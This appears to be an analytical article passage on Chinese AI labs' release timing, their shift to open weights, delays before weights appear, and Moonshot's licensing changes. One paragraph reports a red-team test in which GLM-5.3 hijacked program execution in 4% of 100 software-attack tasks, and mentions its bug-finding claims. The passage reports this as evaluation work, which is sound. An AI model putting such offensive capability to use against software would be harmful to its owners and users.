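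The usual explanation for the February rush is that other labs feared DeepSeek. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026) argues that rumours of V4 arriving before Lunar New Year made them unwilling to wait. The rumours were wrong, and V4 came out 66 days after the holiday. The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year* had reported that DeepSeek planned only a smaller update at first, because the growing size of its next major model had delayed training.

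MiniMax's release of M2.5 fits the Lunar New Year theory best. It came only 54 days after M2.1, which NVIDIA (2026) dates to 20 December, and Recode China AI calls it a fairly incremental upgrade that MiniMax probably timed to answer its rivals. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also released models in February, with no holiday deadline to meet, so competition among all the labs seems a better explanation for the month as a whole.

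Investors may have added to the pressure. Z.ai and MiniMax had recently listed in Hong Kong, and Z.ai's shares rose more than 40% in one day after the company launched GLM-5, raised the price of its coding subscription and announced more chip partners.

Some labs' average intervals have fallen over a year or more. Bunching can explain short gaps within a month, but not this longer decline. The most discussed explanation is that labs now use AI to help build their next models. 新智元 cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude could lead 26% of the company's AI research and development work on its own in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's average interval fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days in the second half, as of 22 September.

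The timing fits, but these averages are based on only eight models. SwiftAlerts also found that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up their releases and DeepSeek was not. It cautions that more money, better management or a decision to release more often could produce the same pattern.

MiniMax reported in early 2026 that M2.5 wrote 80% of the company's new code, according to Recode China AI. Yet the gaps between its next versions grew from 34 days to 75 and then 140. AI may have helped MiniMax's engineers write code faster, but it didn't lead to more frequent releases. Access to chips, training time and the choice of launch date can all delay a model after the code is written.

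## The shift to open weights, and the wait for them

Alibaba and DeepSeek were publishing model weights in 2023, when most Chinese labs kept theirs private. Alibaba released several Qwen chat models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and DeepSeek released its 67B model. US developers had the strongest open model until November 2024, when Alibaba released QwQ 32B Preview. In tests by Artificial Analysis, that model scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 13 times as many parameters.

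That comparison slightly favors QwQ, because QwQ is a reasoning model and Llama 3.1 is not. Among open non-reasoning models, China's lead was still small in mid-2025, when DeepSeek's V3-0324 was two points ahead of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. China's lead was clearer among reasoning models. Artificial Analysis describes DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, as the first open reasoning model to compete with OpenAI's o1.

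### After R1

Most of the Chinese industry was still closed when DeepSeek's R1 came out, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026). Researchers and some organisations that couldn't send private data to an outside service used open models, but few companies chose them by default. R1's MIT licence let businesses put the model straight into their products, and DeepSeek described its training methods openly enough for other labs to learn from them.

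Baidu and Moonshot switched to open weights within six months, Baidu with Ernie 4.5 in June 2025 and Moonshot with Kimi K2 in July. Tencent moved more gradually. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), it first built DeepSeek's models into its consumer products, then from May 2025 opened more of its own models, mainly for images, video and 3D objects.

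Hugging Face credits R1 with the change, and the timing fits. But the company hosts open models and benefits when labs publish more of them, so it may be inclined to see a turning point. Alibaba and Z.ai were also opening models before R1. The behaviour of Baidu and Moonshot is the clearest evidence for R1's influence, because both had been much less open before it.

### Uploads and downloads

Chinese companies published noticeably more between February and July 2025, according to Hugging Face's records. Over the whole year, it counted more than 100 releases from Baidu, up from none in 2024, and eight to nine times as many from ByteDance and Tencent as the year before.

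These are counts of repositories rather than major models, and the two can differ widely. Tencent's uploads grew at least eightfold in 2025, yet Stanford HAI did not include Tencent in its list of 20 organisations with notable models that year. The growth is good evidence that Tencent became more open, but weak evidence of how often it released a new flagship.

Hugging Face found that, among models less than a year old, Chinese models had more downloads than those from any other country, including the United States. A country could lead this ranking after releasing very few models, because a single popular model can collect millions of downloads. The ranking also excludes closed models such as GPT and Claude, and older US models that people still use.

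Counts of derivatives have a similar problem. Hugging Face reports that by mid-2025, developers had built more than 113,000 models on Qwen, compared with 27,000 on Llama and 6,000 on DeepSeek. Qwen leads DeepSeek partly because it has smaller models that run on modest hardware, which makes them easier to adapt than DeepSeek's main models.

### The models that stayed closed

Alibaba changed its policy on releasing the weights of its largest models twice in 2026. It kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May, released the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, and then launched Qwen4-Max without weights on 16 November. Developers can use Qwen4-Max only through Alibaba's apps and cloud service, where a limited preview had opened on 11 November.

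*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the launch with those of earlier Qwen flagships. The contrast holds for Qwen 3.8 Max but not for Qwen 3.7 Max. A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), describes 3.8 as the first Max model whose weights Alibaba published. Qwen4-Max therefore looks more like a return to Alibaba's usual practice than a break with it.

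Alibaba plans to release the weights of small and medium-sized Qwen4 models later, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. These could matter more to most users than the flagship. In August, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point below DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which has about 63 times as many parameters. Willison called the Qwen model "truly astonishing", though he also found that it spent far too long reasoning at its default settings.

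ByteDance has been more consistent, opening specialist and research models but keeping its flagships closed. Its open models include Seed-Coder, for programming, and UI-TARS-1.5, for understanding what is on a computer screen. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports that ByteDance researchers opened Ouro in October 2025. Ouro is an experimental model that runs the same layers several times to get more out of them. Z.ai later used the same kind of design, a looped transformer, in its flagship GLM-5.4.

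ByteDance released its own flagship, Seed 2.1, on 23 June 2026, about four months after Seed2.0. The company offered it through the Doubao app, its coding tool TRAE and its cloud service (杨, 2026, *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*). In August, DoNews' *字节Seed* carried a report that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, was sticking with proprietary models developed entirely in-house.

### How long users wait for the weights

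Even labs that release the weights of their flagship models often sell access first. The table covers four launches from 2026 for which at least the first date is clear.

| Model | First outside access | Weights available | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June | 16 June | 3 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 4 November | 12 days |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | No report by 2 December | At least 9 days |

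Moonshot released the K3.1 Pro weights by its promised date of 4 November, at least by US time. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reported that they came out at 8 a.m. on 5 November in China, when it was still 4 November in the United States. The model itself came out on 24 October by Chinese dates, so the wait was 12 days by either country's dates.

Z.ai released GLM-5.4 first to subscribers to its coding service and said it would open the API after a safety assessment, according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). The API opened on 2 December, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Z.ai had also released GLM-5.3 to subscribers first, in August, when ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported that the weights would come soon.

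The wait for Qwen 3.8 Max is harder to measure. Willison was using the model by 20 July, but the Korean post dates its release to August. If the weights appeared in August, users waited at least 12 days.

Some labs release weights with little or no wait. DeepSeek published the weights of V4-Flash-0731 at launch, and Tencent did the same with Hy4 Preview. DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 was available only through an API when Willison first wrote about it, but he soon added that the weights were on Hugging Face.

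Waits of this length make little difference to how often a lab seems to release models. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3 if both are dated by first access, and 100 days after if both are dated by the release of their weights. The choice of date affects monthly counts more, because K3.1 Pro counts towards October by first access but towards November by the release of its weights.

The waits are also short compared with how long a flagship stays current. K3 was Moonshot's leading model for 99 days, and its weights were available for 88 of them. But a model that people can download may still be too large for them to run. 问舟 calculates that K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Compressing it to half a byte per parameter still leaves 1.4 terabytes, far too much for a consumer graphics card, so most people will use the model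 through a company that hosts it, with or without open weights.

### Moonshot's licences

Moonshot's newer licence is aimed at hosting companies. For Kimi K2, in July 2025, Moonshot added one condition to the MIT licence. Any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

The K3 licence of July 2026 goes further, with its requirement for a separate agreement.

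| | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Large commercial products of any kind | Businesses that sell access to models |
| Revenue threshold | $20 million a month | $20 million over 12 months |
| Requirement | Display the model's name | Reach an agreement with Moonshot |

The new revenue threshold is a twelfth of the old one, and large hosts now need permission; before, they only had to give credit. The new clause counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so a large cloud company would pass the threshold even if it earned nothing from K3. The clause doesn't affect a manufacturer or a bank that runs K3 only for its own staff.

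Willison observes that Moonshot no longer calls the licence a modified MIT licence, and that it describes K3 as "open weight" rather than open source. Other labs have not followed. Z.ai used the standard MIT licence for GLM-5.2, and Tencent and Alibaba used Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, for Hy3 and Qwen 3.8 27B.

### Reasons to open weights, and to withhold them

Hugging Face gives mostly commercial reasons for opening weights. Anyone can try an open model without signing a contract with a Chinese company. Hugging Face reports heavy use of DeepSeek in Southeast Asia and Africa, where low cost and multilingual support also helped. Outside developers then adapt the models and build tools for them at no expense to the lab. This is especially useful to companies with something else to sell. Alibaba can rent computing power to people who use Qwen, and Baidu can draw developers to its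 chips and its programming framework, PaddlePaddle.

The Chinese government encourages openness too. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Willison cites, suggested that Alibaba's decision to open Qwen 3.8 Max may have been influenced by a speech in which Xi Jinping called on his audience to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Thompson's theory is plausible for July, but Alibaba kept the weights of its next flagship closed four months later, so any political pressure still left the company room to choose.

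Revenue is the most obvious reason to hold weights back, although the evidence is mostly indirect. When Moonshot published K3's weights, OpenRouter was already offering the model from seven providers, most at Moonshot's own price. Once a lab opens its weights, it quickly stops being the only seller. An 11-day head start protects some early sales, and the K3 licence lets Moonshot negotiate with the largest hosts afterwards.

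Alibaba published a price list for Qwen4-Max but did not explain why it kept the weights closed. ByteDance's position is easier to understand, since its Doubao app had more than 100 million daily users by December 2025. Hugging Face argues that ByteDance competes through its products, and it has less need than a start-up to win over outside developers.

Z.ai says it is delaying GLM-5.4's weights for safety reasons and plans to publish them "after completing necessary safety hardening". A lab can monitor how people use a hosted model and block accounts, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

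The concern is worth taking seriously. Anthropic's red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, gave GLM-5.3 a set of 100 tasks that involved attacking software. The model took full control of a program's execution in 4% of its attempts, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier GLM-5.2 never succeeded. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Z.ai has also advertised GLM-5.3's skill at finding security flaws, saying the model found more than 2,400 in 269 software projects.

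The delay also benefits Z.ai commercially, because customers have to pay it for GLM-5.4 until it publishes the weights. Its earlier flagships also had a period of paid access, before Z.ai gave safety as a reason. The changes Z.ai makes to the model before publishing the weights, and how long they take, should give a better idea of how much of the delay is due to safety.

### Open models from US developers

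US developers also release open models, but the largest labs rarely open their best ones. Hugging Face highlights OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 4, and Olmo from the non-profit research institute AI2 among the main US releases of 2025. Of these, only Llama 4 was the flagship of a large US lab.

Alibaba plans to keep its Qwen4 flagship closed and release smaller open models, much as Google does with Gemini and Gemma. ByteDance's approach is even closer to a US lab's. The contrast between open Chinese labs and closed US ones now fits DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai much better than it does China's largest technology companies.

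Some US open models are built on Chinese ones. In November 2025 the US company Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1, which it made by further training DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face calls Cogito v2.1 the leading US open-weight model of the time.
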